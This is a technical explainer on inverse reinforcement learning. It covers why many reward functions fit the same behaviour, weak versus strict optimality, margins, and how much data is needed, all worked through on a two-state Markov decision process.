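# Stricter definitions of optimality in inverse reinforcement learning

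## Why many reward functions explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts with the observed behaviour of an agent, called the expert, and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

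*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of a self-driving car merging onto a congested freeway. To merge safely, the car needs a model of the driver already in the lane, including how that driver trades speed against safety. Few drivers could write this trade-off down as a formula, but IRL can estimate it from existing recordings of traffic on entry ramps. In an early application of IRL, researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter.

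Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who only wants to copy the expert can use an inferred reward that differs from the expert's real one, as long as it helps the copying, but someone who wants to know the expert's preferences needs the real one. Finding it is a basic difficulty for IRL because an agent can have many different reasons for doing the same thing, and collecting more recordings of the same behaviour does not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Stuart Russell with noticing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

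### Markov decision processes

Most work on IRL describes the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function and a discount factor. The reward can depend on the state alone, written r(s), or on both the state and the action, written r(s,a). The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t.

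A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts there and follows the policy. If the agent instead takes some action a first and follows the policy afterwards, it can expect r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state and E is the average over the places it might be. The advantage of action a is the difference between the two:

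advantage of a in s = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the agent would gain by deviating from its policy once.

The example throughout is a small MDP with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Staying always keeps the agent where it is, and moving always takes it to the other state. The discount factor is 1/2. The expert moves from A and stays in B, so it ends up in B and remains there.

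Suppose the reward is 1 for every step spent in B and 0 for every step in A. An expert in B collects 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so V(B) = 2. From A, it collects nothing on the first step and then half of V(B), so V(A) = 1. If it stayed in A for one step before moving, it would collect nothing on that step and then half of V(A), which is 1/2. Staying in A therefore has an advantage of 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so the expert is right to move.

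### The feasible set

On the ordinary definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy does better. This is weak optimality, because other policies may do equally well. An expert's policy is optimal in every state exactly when no action has a positive advantage, measured against that policy. This is because a rival policy's value minus the expert's equals the expected discounted sum of the advantages of the actions the rival takes. If none of those advantages is positive, no rival can do better. The actions the expert takes must then have an advantage of exactly zero, because their average advantage, weighted by how often the expert takes them, is always zero and none is positive.

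The feasible set is the collection of all reward functions that pass this test for a given expert in a given environment. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, found a formula for its members. A reward function is feasible if and only if someone can write it as

r(s,a) = −ζ(s,a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

where V is any function of the state, and ζ is a penalty that is zero on the actions the expert takes and zero or more on the actions it does not take.

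One direction is just the definition of the advantage, rearranged to put r on the left, with −ζ standing for the advantage. For the other direction, choose any V and any allowed ζ and compute r from them. On the expert's own actions the penalty vanishes, so V(s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]. That is the equation a value function has to satisfy, and with γ below 1 it has only one solution. So the arbitrary V turns out to be the expert's value function, the advantages are −ζ, and none of them is positive. (For problems that end after a fixed number of steps, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, print the same formula with a plus sign before the next state's value. The minus sign is correct.)

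The formula also shows how large the set is. With S states, K actions and an expert who takes one action per state, there are S free values of V and S(K − 1) free penalties, for a total of SK numbers, as many as a reward function on state-action pairs has. Observing the expert therefore rules out some reward functions through inequalities, but does not reduce the number of dimensions. The set is also unbounded, because multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number gives another feasible reward.

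### The feasible set in the two-state example

In the first case, rewards depend only on the state. The expert stays in B forever, so V(B) = 2r(B). From A it receives r(A) and then half of V(B), so V(A) = r(A) + r(B). There are two deviations to check.

- Staying in A gives r(A) + ½[r(A) + r(B)]. Subtracting V(A) leaves an advantage of ½[r(A) − r(B)].
- Moving out of B gives r(B) + ½[r(A) + r(B)]. Subtracting V(B) leaves ½[r(A) − r(B)] again.

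Neither is positive if and only if r(B) is at least r(A), so the feasible set contains every reward function that satisfies this inequality. We can infer from the expert's behaviour that B is no worse than A, but not how much better it is or whether either place is good.

Rewards on state-action pairs involve four numbers. Now V(B) = 2r(B,stay) and V(A) = r(A,move) + r(B,stay). Staying in A has the advantage r(A,stay) + ½V(A) − V(A), which is r(A,stay) − ½V(A). Moving out of B has the advantage r(B,move) + ½V(A) − V(B). Requiring both to be zero or less gives

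r(A,stay) ≤ ½[r(A,move) + r(B,stay)]

r(B,move) ≤ 1.5 r(B,stay) − 0.5 r(A,move)

The rewards for the two actions the expert takes can have any value, and its behaviour only sets upper bounds on the rewards for the actions it does not take. If the reward must be the same for both actions in a state, both inequalities reduce to r(A) ≤ r(B), as expected.

### Zero, constant and shaped rewards

Some rewards explain any expert's behaviour in any environment. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns zero, so every policy is optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate and of no practical use for that reason. The formula produces it when V = 0 and there are no penalties. A constant reward c has the same defect, because every policy earns c/(1 − γ). The formula produces this reward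 from V = c/(1 − γ).

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state, called a potential. Over a whole path, the potential added on arriving at a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, because both have equal weight. Only −Φ of the starting state remains. This shifts every policy's value from that state by the same amount, so the policies' ranking does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, any other transformation apart from positive rescaling can make the optimal policy for the new reward suboptimal for the old one.

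The last two terms of the feasible-set formula are a potential shaping term with Φ = −V. Every feasible reward therefore consists of penalties on actions the expert does not take, plus a potential shaping term. A constant reward is the zero reward plus such a term.

Here are six rewards that all pass in the two-state example, with the advantages of the two actions the expert avoids.

| Reward | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Advantage of staying in A | Advantage of moving out of B |
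|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Being in B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Being in B, shaped | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −½ | −½ |
| Penalty for staying in A | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Doing what the expert does | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Shaping the reward in the third row with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2 gives the reward in the fourth. The third row rewards the agent for being in B. The fourth gives it 1 for the move action in A, −1 for the move action in B, and nothing for being in B. Both rewards produce the same advantages, so no observation of optimal behaviour in this environment can distinguish them. The last row has a counterpart in any environment, because a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for everything else makes a deterministic expert optimal.

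In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) argue that the ambiguity is harmless whenever all the compatible rewards lead to the same result in the intended application. For planning in the original environment, the third and fourth rows are interchangeable, while the first two are useless.

The third and fourth rewards can lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose somebody swaps the effects of the two actions in A, so that "stay" now leads to B and "move" leaves the agent in A. An agent with the third reward chooses "stay", reaches B and remains there. An agent with the fourth reward keeps choosing "move" in A for ever, collecting a point each time, and never reaches B. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward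 Centroids*, treat this as the central problem of using IRL in new settings, because carrying behaviour over to new conditions is one of the main reasons for inferring a reward instead of copying the policy.

### Three responses to the ambiguity

One response is to restrict the class of rewards before looking at any behaviour. The most common restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state, which reduces the example from four unknowns to two. Another restriction is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the next car. Normalisations, which fix part of the reward by convention, are also restrictions of this kind. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers one normalisation from econometrics and one from machine learning.

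A restriction of this kind makes an assumption about what the expert can care about, and that assumption can be badly wrong. If the expert in the two-state example instead stays put in both states, the only state rewards that make its policy optimal are constant ones, which are degenerate explanations. Rewards on state-action pairs can easily explain the same behaviour, perhaps with a penalty for moving. Restricting rewards to states also doesn't rule out the zero reward, because it is itself a function of the state.

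A second response is to change the definition of "optimal". Every IRL method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's reward relates to its policy, and weak optimality is only one option. One could require the expert's policy to be the only optimal one, or replace optimality with an objective that includes a bonus for randomness, as maximum-entropy methods do. Either change gives the feasible set a new membership condition, which excludes some rewards that weak optimality allowed.

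The third response leaves the feasible set unchanged and uses a rule to pick one reward from it. Metelli and colleagues describe an IRL algorithm this way, as a choice function that takes an IRL problem and returns one feasible reward. The field also began with this approach. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, used the term degeneracy for the existence of a large set of such rewards, and proposed heuristics for choosing one that "maximally differentiates" the observed policy from others.

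Their analysis begins with rewards on states. Label the expert's action in every state a₁. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, Pₐ the matrix under another action a, I the identity matrix and R the list of rewards, one per state. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is just the expert's value function, so the condition is that the expert's action leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. In the two-state example it reduces to V(B) ≥ V(A), which is r(B) ≥ r(A) again.

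The selection rule is then a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard methods solve efficiently. Each reward function gets a score. For each state, the score includes the gap in this inequality between the expert's action and the next best one. These gaps are summed over all states, minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, because Ng and Russell regarded small rewards as simpler. The rule selects the feasible reward function with the highest score. Every reward must lie between −Rmax and Rmax, since otherwise the gaps could grow without limit.

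In the example, the gap is r(B) − r(A) in both states, so the score is 2[r(B) − r(A)] − λ(|r(A)| + |r(B)|). With Rmax = 1, the best choice is r(A) = −1 and r(B) = 1 when λ is below 2, and zero everywhere when λ is above 2. Skanda Vaidyanath's review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that Ng and Russell noticed this jump in general. The solution is the zero reward above some critical λ and is bounded away from zero below it. Vaidyanath advises setting λ just below the critical value.

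The zero reward therefore remains feasible under the selection rule. It usually scores badly, but it wins if the penalty is heavy enough. A definition of optimality tests each reward on its own, whereas a selection rule compares it with the other feasible rewards. Raising Rmax from 1 to 2 changes the selected reward from (−1, 1) to (−2, 2), although nothing about the expert has changed. If the expert's true reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, the rule fails to select it at any λ below 2, even though the expert is optimal, as assumed.

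The literature does not always distinguish between constraining the set of feasible rewards and choosing among those that remain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents Ng and Russell's proposal as a requirement that the expert beat every alternative by a margin. Their linear programme requires less, since its constraints allow a gap of zero and the gap appears only in the objective. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) separates the two steps more clearly. It first adds constraints that shrink the feasible set, then chooses the remaining reward that gives the largest gap in return between the demonstrators and a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse.

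Later selection rules have other aims. In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how they use a feasible set when the environment changes. Some pick an arbitrary member, which often fails in experiments. Others guard against the worst member, which can be too cautious, and a third group averages over the set. Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging, and propose the centroid, or mean reward, of a bounded part of the set. Their paper *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) shows that for some applications a well-chosen reward can beat an arbitrary feasible one even if it lies outside the feasible set. Such a reward can be a reasonable tool for performing well under uncertainty, but it can't describe what the expert wants, because it is inconsistent with the expert's behaviour.

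A stricter definition of optimality makes an assumption about the expert. If an expert is indifferent between two actions and always takes the first, its policy is weakly optimal for its true reward. Requiring that policy to be the only optimal one would rule out the true reward.

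## Requiring the expert's actions to be the only optimal ones

Under strict optimality, a reward function is feasible only if the expert's policy is the only optimal policy for it. Every action the expert avoids must be worse than the one it takes. Constant rewards, including the zero reward, are not feasible because they make every policy optimal.

### The case for strictness

An explanation of a choice should give a reason for making that choice over others. A reward that is zero everywhere gives an agent no reason to prefer either leaving A or staying there, so it does not explain the expert's behaviour. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) calls such rewards feasible in theory but undesirable in practice, because they do not distinguish the expert's policy from others.

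In the two-state example, four policies take one fixed action in each state. All four are optimal under the zero reward. Two are optimal under the penalty for staying in A, since the agent must move from A but can do anything in B. Only the expert's policy is optimal under the reward for being in B. Suppose that the agent picks at random from whichever of these policies are optimal. The expert's behaviour then has a probability of 1/4 under the zero reward, 1/2 under the penalty and 1 under the reward for being in B, so observing it favours the reward for being in B over the zero reward by four to one. With ten states and four actions in each, there are 4¹⁰ such policies, and the ratio between a strictly feasible reward and the zero reward is over a million to one.

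This is a good argument for preferring strictly feasible rewards, but it doesn't quite justify excluding the others. A probability of 1/4 is not zero, and the argument assumes that the agent chooses randomly among optimal policies.

Strictness also matters to anyone who wants to use the inferred reward. If a planning algorithm searches for an optimal policy in the original environment, a strictly feasible reward guarantees that it will find the expert's policy. With the zero reward, it could return any policy. With the penalty for staying in A, it could return one that endlessly leaves and returns to B, which is nothing like the expert's behavior.

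A weaker requirement is that the expert do better than a particular bad policy. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework* selects a reward by maximising the gap in expected reward between the expert and a suboptimal policy, such as one that chooses every action with equal probability. In numerical experiments, this method found non-degenerate rewards from a small number of suboptimal trajectories. But a reward can make the expert better than a random agent without making it better than every other policy. Under the penalty for staying in A, the expert earns 0 from either state, while the random agent earns an average of −3/4 from A and −1/4 from B. The policy that keeps leaving B and returning also earns 0.

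### The condition for a unique optimum

The expert's policy is the only one that is optimal from every starting state exactly when every action it avoids has a negative advantage. Another policy's value minus the expert's is the expected discounted sum of the advantages of the other policy's actions. A policy that differs from the expert's must, in some state, sometimes take an action the expert avoids. If it starts in that state, the first term of the sum is negative and no later term is positive, so it does worse than the expert's policy.

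Conversely, suppose that an action the expert avoids in some state has zero advantage. A policy that always takes this action in that state, and copies the expert elsewhere, takes only actions with zero advantage. It does as well as the expert from every state, so the expert's policy is not the only optimal one.

When rewards depend only on the state, the matrix condition from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives the same test. The current state's reward is the same for every action, so it cancels when actions are compared, and each entry of (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the advantage of action a in one state, divided by −γ. Weak optimality requires every entry to be at least zero. If all entries are positive, every avoided action has a negative advantage and the policy is uniquely optimal.

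The stricter definition changes the feasible-set formula only by requiring the penalty ζ to be greater than zero for any action the expert avoids. The function V can be chosen as freely as before.

The zero reward, the constant reward and the penalty for staying in A fail because each has a zero in one of the advantage columns of the earlier table. The other three rewards in the table pass, including the reward for being in B and its shaped version. These two have the same advantages, so no condition on advantages, however strict, can admit one and exclude the other.

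### Three geometric regimes

Some policies are not strictly optimal for any reward of the permitted kind. Komanduru and Honorio show when this happens for rewards defined on states by interpreting the matrix condition geometrically.

Each state i and avoided action a define a point F, which is row i of (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ and has one coordinate per state. Multiplying each coordinate by the reward in that state and adding up gives the entry that must not be negative. In the two-state example, the points for staying in A and for moving out of B are both (−1, 1), so both sums are r(B) − r(A).

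The reward function is also a list of one number per state, so it defines a direction from the origin. The line through the origin at right angles to that direction (a plane or hyperplane if there are more than two states) divides the space in two. The policy is optimal if every point F lies on the line or on the reward's side of it, and strictly optimal if every point lies on the reward's side. Whether any reward function can meet either condition depends on where the origin is relative to the convex hull of the points (the smallest convex shape that contains them all).

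- **Regime 1.** The origin is inside the hull. The points surround it, so any line through the origin has points on both sides, and no non-zero reward makes the policy optimal.
- **Regime 2.** The origin is on the boundary of the hull. Some non-zero rewards make the policy optimal, but each of them puts at least one point on the line. The action belonging to that point ties with the expert's, so the policy is never strictly optimal.
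- **Regime 3.** The origin is outside the hull. Infinitely many rewards make the policy optimal, even if rescaled copies count as one, and some make it strictly optimal.

The example is in Regime 3, because its hull is the single point (−1, 1).

Regime 1 can't occur in the setting that Komanduru and Honorio analyse, because every policy is optimal for any constant reward, including nonzero ones. It becomes possible if a normalisation rules out nonzero constant rewards, for instance by fixing the reward in A at zero. Without such a normalisation, every problem is in Regime 2 or Regime 3, and strict optimality leaves either no rewards or infinitely many.

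### An expert who alternates

Take the same two states and a new expert, who moves from A and also moves from B, and so goes back and forth for ever. With rewards on states and a discount factor of 1/2, its values are

V(A) = [4r(A) + 2r(B)]/3

V(B) = [2r(A) + 4r(B)]/3

Moving from A is optimal only if B is at least as valuable as A, which requires r(B) ≥ r(A). Likewise, moving from B is optimal only if r(A) ≥ r(B). The two rewards must therefore be equal, so only constant rewards fit. Under a constant reward, staying is as good as moving, so strict optimality excludes constant rewards too and the feasible set is empty.

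In the geometric picture, the two points are (−2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −2/3). Their hull is the line segment between them, and the origin is its midpoint. A segment has no interior in the plane, so the origin is on the hull's boundary and the problem is in Regime 2.

We can see this without algebra. Suppose the agent starts in A or B with equal probability. Whether it alternates or never moves, it has a 50% chance of being in each state at every later step. The two policies therefore have the same expected reward from this random start, whatever the reward in each state. If alternating did better from A, it would do worse from B. The expert who never moves, who is also optimal only under constant rewards, is in Regime 2 for the same reason.

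Paying for the act of moving restores a solution. Let the reward be 1 for moving and 0 for staying, in either state. The alternating expert then has a value of 2 everywhere. Staying once gives 0 now and half of 2 later, for a total of 1, so its advantage is −1 in both states and the expert is strictly optimal. In general, a reward on state-action pairs passes if

r(A,stay) < [2r(A,move) + r(B,move)]/3

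r(B,stay) < [r(A,move) + 2r(B,move)]/3

An empty feasible set is useful because it shows that one of the assumptions is wrong. Either the expert cares about something other than which state it is in, or its behavior isn't strictly optimal. Under weak optimality, the same study would end with a constant reward, and the procedure would give no sign of a problem.

Skalse and colleagues discuss restricting rewards to states. The restriction is usually a formality when someone is designing a task, because adding auxiliary states to the MDP can reproduce any reward on transitions. Here, one could split A into "in A, having just moved" and "in A, having just stayed", do the same for B, and give a reward of 1 in the states that follow a move. But an observer inferring a reward may have no data on the auxiliary states, so the restriction is then a real assumption about the agent. In this example,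 the observer can get the data from the record of the expert's actions, and the larger MDP has a state reward for which alternating is strictly optimal.

When rewards are defined on state-action pairs, the strict requirement always leaves at least one feasible reward for an expert who takes one action per state. A reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other gives every avoided action an advantage of −1, in any environment. Strictness excludes a reward that would fit every policy, but if the class of rewards is flexible enough, each policy still has a reward that fits it. We learn no more about the agent's aims from such a reward than from a list of its actions.

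Komanduru and Honorio give another reason to avoid Regime 2. An observer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples, and if the origin is exactly on the boundary of the hull, small estimation errors can move it inside or outside the hull. They conclude that solving such problems would take an infinite number of samples, and they assume Regime 3 for the rest of their analysis.

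The alternating expert is an exception. Provided that the estimates make "move" more likely than "stay" to change the state, the same two inequalities hold only if A and B have equal value, so only constant rewards fit. More samples would not change that. The problem can arise if we add a third state C, from which the expert goes to A, while the alternative is to remain in C. The expert still alternates between A and B. If staying in A is perfectly safe, A and B must again have equal value and no reward is strict. If staying in A carries a one-in-a-million chance of landing in C, strict rewards exist. Under such a reward, C is bad, A is very slightly better than B, and the expert leaves A to avoid the risk. A few thousand samples would almost certainly not distinguish these two environments.

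### Experts who randomise

Under strict optimality, no reward can explain an expert who randomises. Suppose an expert tosses a coin in A to decide whether to stay or move, and always stays in B. If this policy is optimal, both actions in A have an advantage of zero, so an agent that always moves from A, or always stays there, does equally well. The coin-tossing policy is therefore never the only optimal one, and its strictly feasible set is empty even with rewards on state-action pairs.

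Lindner and colleagues attach a remark about uniqueness to their test for feasible rewards, and it needs a qualification for this reason. They state that the expert's policy is uniquely optimal if every action it never takes has a strictly negative advantage. That is true of an expert who takes one action per state. For the coin-tosser, consider a reward of 1/2 for staying in A, 1 for staying in B and 0 for moving. From A, staying for ever is worth 1, and so is moving to B and remaining there. Moving out of B, the only action the expert never takes, has an advantage of −3/2. The condition holds, yet there are infinitely many optimal policies, one for each way of weighting the coin. (The lemma also contains a misprint. It requires a zero advantage for actions with a probability of zero or more, where it should be more than zero. Read literally, this would force every advantage to be zero.)

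A better requirement is that such experts take all the optimal actions and no others. Skalse and colleagues call an optimal policy maximally supportive if it takes every optimal action with positive probability. An expert who takes one action per state is maximally supportive only if that action is the sole optimal one, so for deterministic experts this requirement is the same as strict optimality.

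Their Theorem 3.2 describes exactly what such a policy reveals. It uses the idea of an optimality-preserving transformation. A reward R₂ is an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ of the state such that, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality if and only if a is optimal in s under R₁. (They let the reward depend on the next state s′ as well, and the expectation averages over it.) The theorem is that a maximally supportive optimal policy determines the reward up to these transformations. Two rewards are compatible with the same maximally supportive policy exactly when each is such a transformation of the other.

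The proof first shows that Ψ must be the optimal value function for R₂. In every state, at least one action is optimal under R₁, so at least one action reaches equality, and none exceeds it. Ψ(s) is therefore the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted next-state Ψ that any action offers. This is the Bellman optimality equation for R₂, and its only solution is the optimal value function. The actions that reach equality are therefore exactly the optimal actions under R₂, and by the "if and only if" clause they are also exactly the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if R₂ has the same optimal actions as R₁, its optimal value function serves as Ψ.

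Rearranging the condition gives the feasible-set formula again, with Ψ in place of V and a positive penalty on every action the expert avoids. The words "only if" keep the penalty above zero. Without them, an avoided action could also reach equality, so its penalty could be zero, and the zero reward would again be feasible for every expert.

Skalse and colleagues note that, without this assumption, the ambiguity no longer fits their framework, which sorts rewards into groups of mutually equivalent ones. In the two-state example, the zero reward shares an optimal policy with the reward for being in A and another with the reward for being in B. But those two rewards share no optimal policy, since the agent must go to A to maximize the first and to B to maximize the second. Sharing an optimal policy is therefore not an equivalence relation, so it can't divide rewards into groups.

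For the coin-tossing expert, the requirement gives

r(A,stay) = ½[r(A,move) + r(B,stay)]

r(B,move) < 1.5 r(B,stay) − 0.5 r(A,move)

The equation comes from the coin toss, which shows that the expert is indifferent between its two options in A. It reduces the feasible set from four dimensions to three. Weak optimality would have given the same equation, because actions that an optimal expert takes always have zero advantage. The stricter definition adds the "<" in the second line. If rewards depend only on the state, the equation reduces to r(A) = r(B), which makes moving out of B optimal as well. The expert never moves out of B, so no state-only reward satisfies the stricter definition.

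If an expert sometimes takes every action in every state, all its actions must be equally good. Every penalty is then zero, and the feasible rewards are the zero reward and its shaped versions, including the constants. The requirement therefore allows the zero reward as an explanation of this expert's behaviour, although it rejects that explanation for an agent that always does the same thing. The requirement depends on the assumption that an indifferent agent would vary its behaviour.

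The actual probabilities do not affect the feasible set, so an expert who stays in A 90% of the time has the same feasible set as one who stays 50% of the time. Skalse and colleagues assume that the choice of policy depends only on which actions are optimal, in order to exclude odd cases such as an agent that encodes its whole reward function in the decimal digits of a probability.

They concede that maximal support may be a demanding assumption, but argue that the consequences of getting it wrong are mild for someone who wants to find a good policy. Suppose the expert is optimal but takes only some of its optimal actions. The inferred reward will wrongly make the rest suboptimal. An agent that optimises this reward will take only actions the expert took, all of which are optimal, so it loses nothing in the original environment. However, the inferred reward misdescribes the expert's preferences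 wherever the true reward has ties.

The assumption can also lead to errors when observations are incomplete. Suppose an expert is indifferent in B and leaves it once in every hundred visits. Someone who watches 100 visits has a 37% chance of never seeing it leave. Under weak optimality, an observer who never sees it leave would conclude that leaving B is no better than staying, which is true. Under the stricter definition, the same observer would conclude that leaving is worse, and would exclude the expert's true reward.

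### Rewards close to the boundary

If at least one reward makes the expert's actions the only optimal ones, requiring strict optimality removes very little of the weakly feasible set. The excluded rewards all lie on the boundary of that set, and each has strictly feasible rewards arbitrarily close to it.

For a fixed policy, the advantages under the sum of two rewards are the sums of the advantages under each. Adding a millionth of a strictly feasible reward to any weakly feasible reward with a tie therefore produces a strictly feasible one, because the avoided actions had advantages of zero or less and each now has something negative added to it. The new reward differs from the excluded one by an amount too small to measure. Starting from the zero reward, this gives a reward of 0 in A and 0.000001 in B. The same argument applies to maximally supportive experts, because adding two rewards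 also preserves the equations for the actions they take.

Excluding the boundary makes no difference to many statistical methods. A reward drawn at random from the weakly feasible set, using any smooth probability density, has zero chance of producing an exact tie. A researcher who starts with such a density over rewards and updates it on the expert's behaviour will therefore reach the same conclusions under either definition. But the missing boundary can cause problems for optimisation methods. For example, there is no smallest strictly feasible reward, because halving any such reward gives a smaller one that is also strictly feasible.

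Part of this objection concerns only the scale of the reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change what an optimal agent prefers, so a reward of 0.000001 for being in B explains the expert's behaviour as well as a reward of 1 does. In the original two-state example with rewards on states, every strictly feasible reward is a constant plus a positive multiple of the reward for being in B. If scale is ignored, removing the boundary achieves a lot, because it narrows the possibilities from "B is better or they are equal" to "B is better", which fully describes the expert's preference between the two states.

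Rescaling the reward doesn't answer the objection when some gaps are much smaller than others. For example, a reward on state-action pairs could be −1 for staying in A, −0.000001 for moving out of B and 0 for the expert's own actions. The avoided actions then have advantages of −1 and −0.000001, so the reward meets the requirement. But it favors the expert's action strongly in A and only barely in B, and multiplying it by a million would leave the same imbalance. Leaving B at every opportunity and coming straight back lowers the total reward by only about 0.0000013, so a planning algorithm that stops within 0.01 of the best possible value could easily return that policy instead of the expert's. To exclude such a reward, a definition has to specify how much worse the avoided actions must be, which is the purpose of a margin.

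## Requiring a minimum gap between the expert's action and the rest

A margin requirement allows a reward only if every action the expert avoids has an advantage of −β or lower, for a chosen β > 0. With β = 0.01, a reward of 0.000001 for being in B fails, because staying in A for one step has an advantage of −0.0000005, which is above −0.01. The zero reward and every reward close enough to it also fail.

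### Fixing the scale

On its own, requiring a minimum gap excludes very little, because rescaling a reward also rescales its advantages. In a finite MDP, any strictly feasible reward therefore meets any margin when multiplied by a large enough number. A margin excludes a preference, rather than just small-scale rewards that express it, only once we fix the reward's scale.

One convention limits every reward to between −1 and 1. Komanduru and Honorio, who work with rewards on states, instead require the absolute values of the rewards to sum to 1. They also measure the gap by the entries of Ng and Russell's matrix condition, which are the advantages divided by −γ. In the two-state example, a gap of 1 in their units corresponds to an advantage of −1/2.

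The gap in the example is r(B) − r(A) in both states. If |r(A)| + |r(B)| = 1, the largest possible margin is 1, and every pair (r(A), r(B)) with r(A) ≤ 0 ≤ r(B) attains it, including (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−½, ½). If each reward could instead lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the largest margin would be 2, and only (−1, 1) would attain it.

The rescaling convention affects which rewards pass, sometimes arbitrarily. For example, the reward (1, 2), which gives 1 in A and 2 in B, is (0, 1) plus a constant, so both rank all policies in the same way. But rescaling (1, 2) so that its absolute values sum to 1 gives (1/3, 2/3), with a gap of only 1/3. A required margin of 1/2 would exclude this reward and admit (0, 1), even though no behaviour in this environment could distinguish them.

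Dividing the smallest gap by the largest could avoid the problem, since neither rescaling nor potential shaping changes that ratio. The reward for being in B has a ratio of 1. The lopsided reward from the end of the last section, with advantages of −1 and −0.000001, has a ratio of 0.000001. However, a low ratio doesn't always mean the explanation is bad, since a hiker may care a lot about staying away from a cliff and hardly at all about which of two safe paths to take.

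### β-strict separability

Komanduru and Honorio use the margin to work out how much data an observer needs. They call an IRL problem β-strictly separable if at least one reward, with absolute values summing to 1, has a gap of at least β for every avoided action in every state. Whether a problem meets this condition depends on both the environment and the expert's policy. Only some reward has to have the gap, so the expert's true reward may not have it. The two-state example is β-strictly separable for every β up to 1.

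A problem is separable for some positive β exactly when it is in Regime 3, where the origin lies outside the convex hull of the points F. The largest such β is the distance from the origin to the hull, measured by the largest coordinate in absolute value. In the example, the hull is the single point (−1, 1), so the largest β is 1.

To find a reward, they adapt the support vector machine, a method that separates groups of points with a line or hyperplane and leaves as much room as possible on either side. Here it separates the points F from the origin. The method chooses the reward with the smallest size, meaning the sum of its absolute values, among those that satisfy

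(gap of action a in state s) ≥ 1

for every state and every avoided action. Asking for a gap of 1 rather than a gap above zero loses nothing, because we can scale any strictly feasible reward up until its smallest gap is 1. And finding the smallest reward with a gap of 1 amounts to finding the largest gap for a reward of size 1. With exact transition probabilities, the chosen reward has size 1/β, where β is the largest possible margin.

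In practice the observer estimates the transition probabilities from samples. Suppose that every coordinate of every point F is then wrong by at most ε. Komanduru and Honorio show that if ε is at most β/2, a reward that satisfies the estimated constraints also makes the expert's policy optimal in the real environment.

An error of ε in each coordinate changes a reward's gaps by at most ε times the reward's size. Smaller rewards are therefore safer, so the method picks the smallest reward whose estimated gaps are all at least 1. By assumption, some reward of size 1 has true gaps of at least β, so its estimated gaps are at least β − ε. Dividing this reward by β − ε gives a reward of size 1/(β − ε) with estimated gaps of at least 1. Since this reward satisfies the constraints, the one the method picks has a size of at most 1/(β − ε).

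The chosen reward has estimated gaps of at least 1, so its true gaps are at least

1 − ε/(β − ε)

This is zero or more when ε ≤ β/2. When ε = β/2, the argument guarantees only weak optimality. When ε = β/3, the true gaps are at least 1/2, and the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

### How much data the observer needs

The number of samples m has to be large enough to bring ε below β/2. Let n be the number of states, k the number of actions and δ the acceptable probability of failure, and suppose that the agent can reach every state from its starting state in one step with probability at least α. Komanduru and Honorio prove that the method succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

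m ≥ (64/αβ²) × [((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² × log(4nk/δ)

The β² appears because halving a sampling error takes four times as much data. The term in square brackets reflects how small errors in transition probabilities accumulate when the agent looks many steps ahead.

They summarise the bound as order n² log(nk)/β², treating α as a constant. But n probabilities of at least α cannot sum to more than 1, so α is at most 1/n. The bound as they state it therefore grows at least as fast as n³ log(nk).

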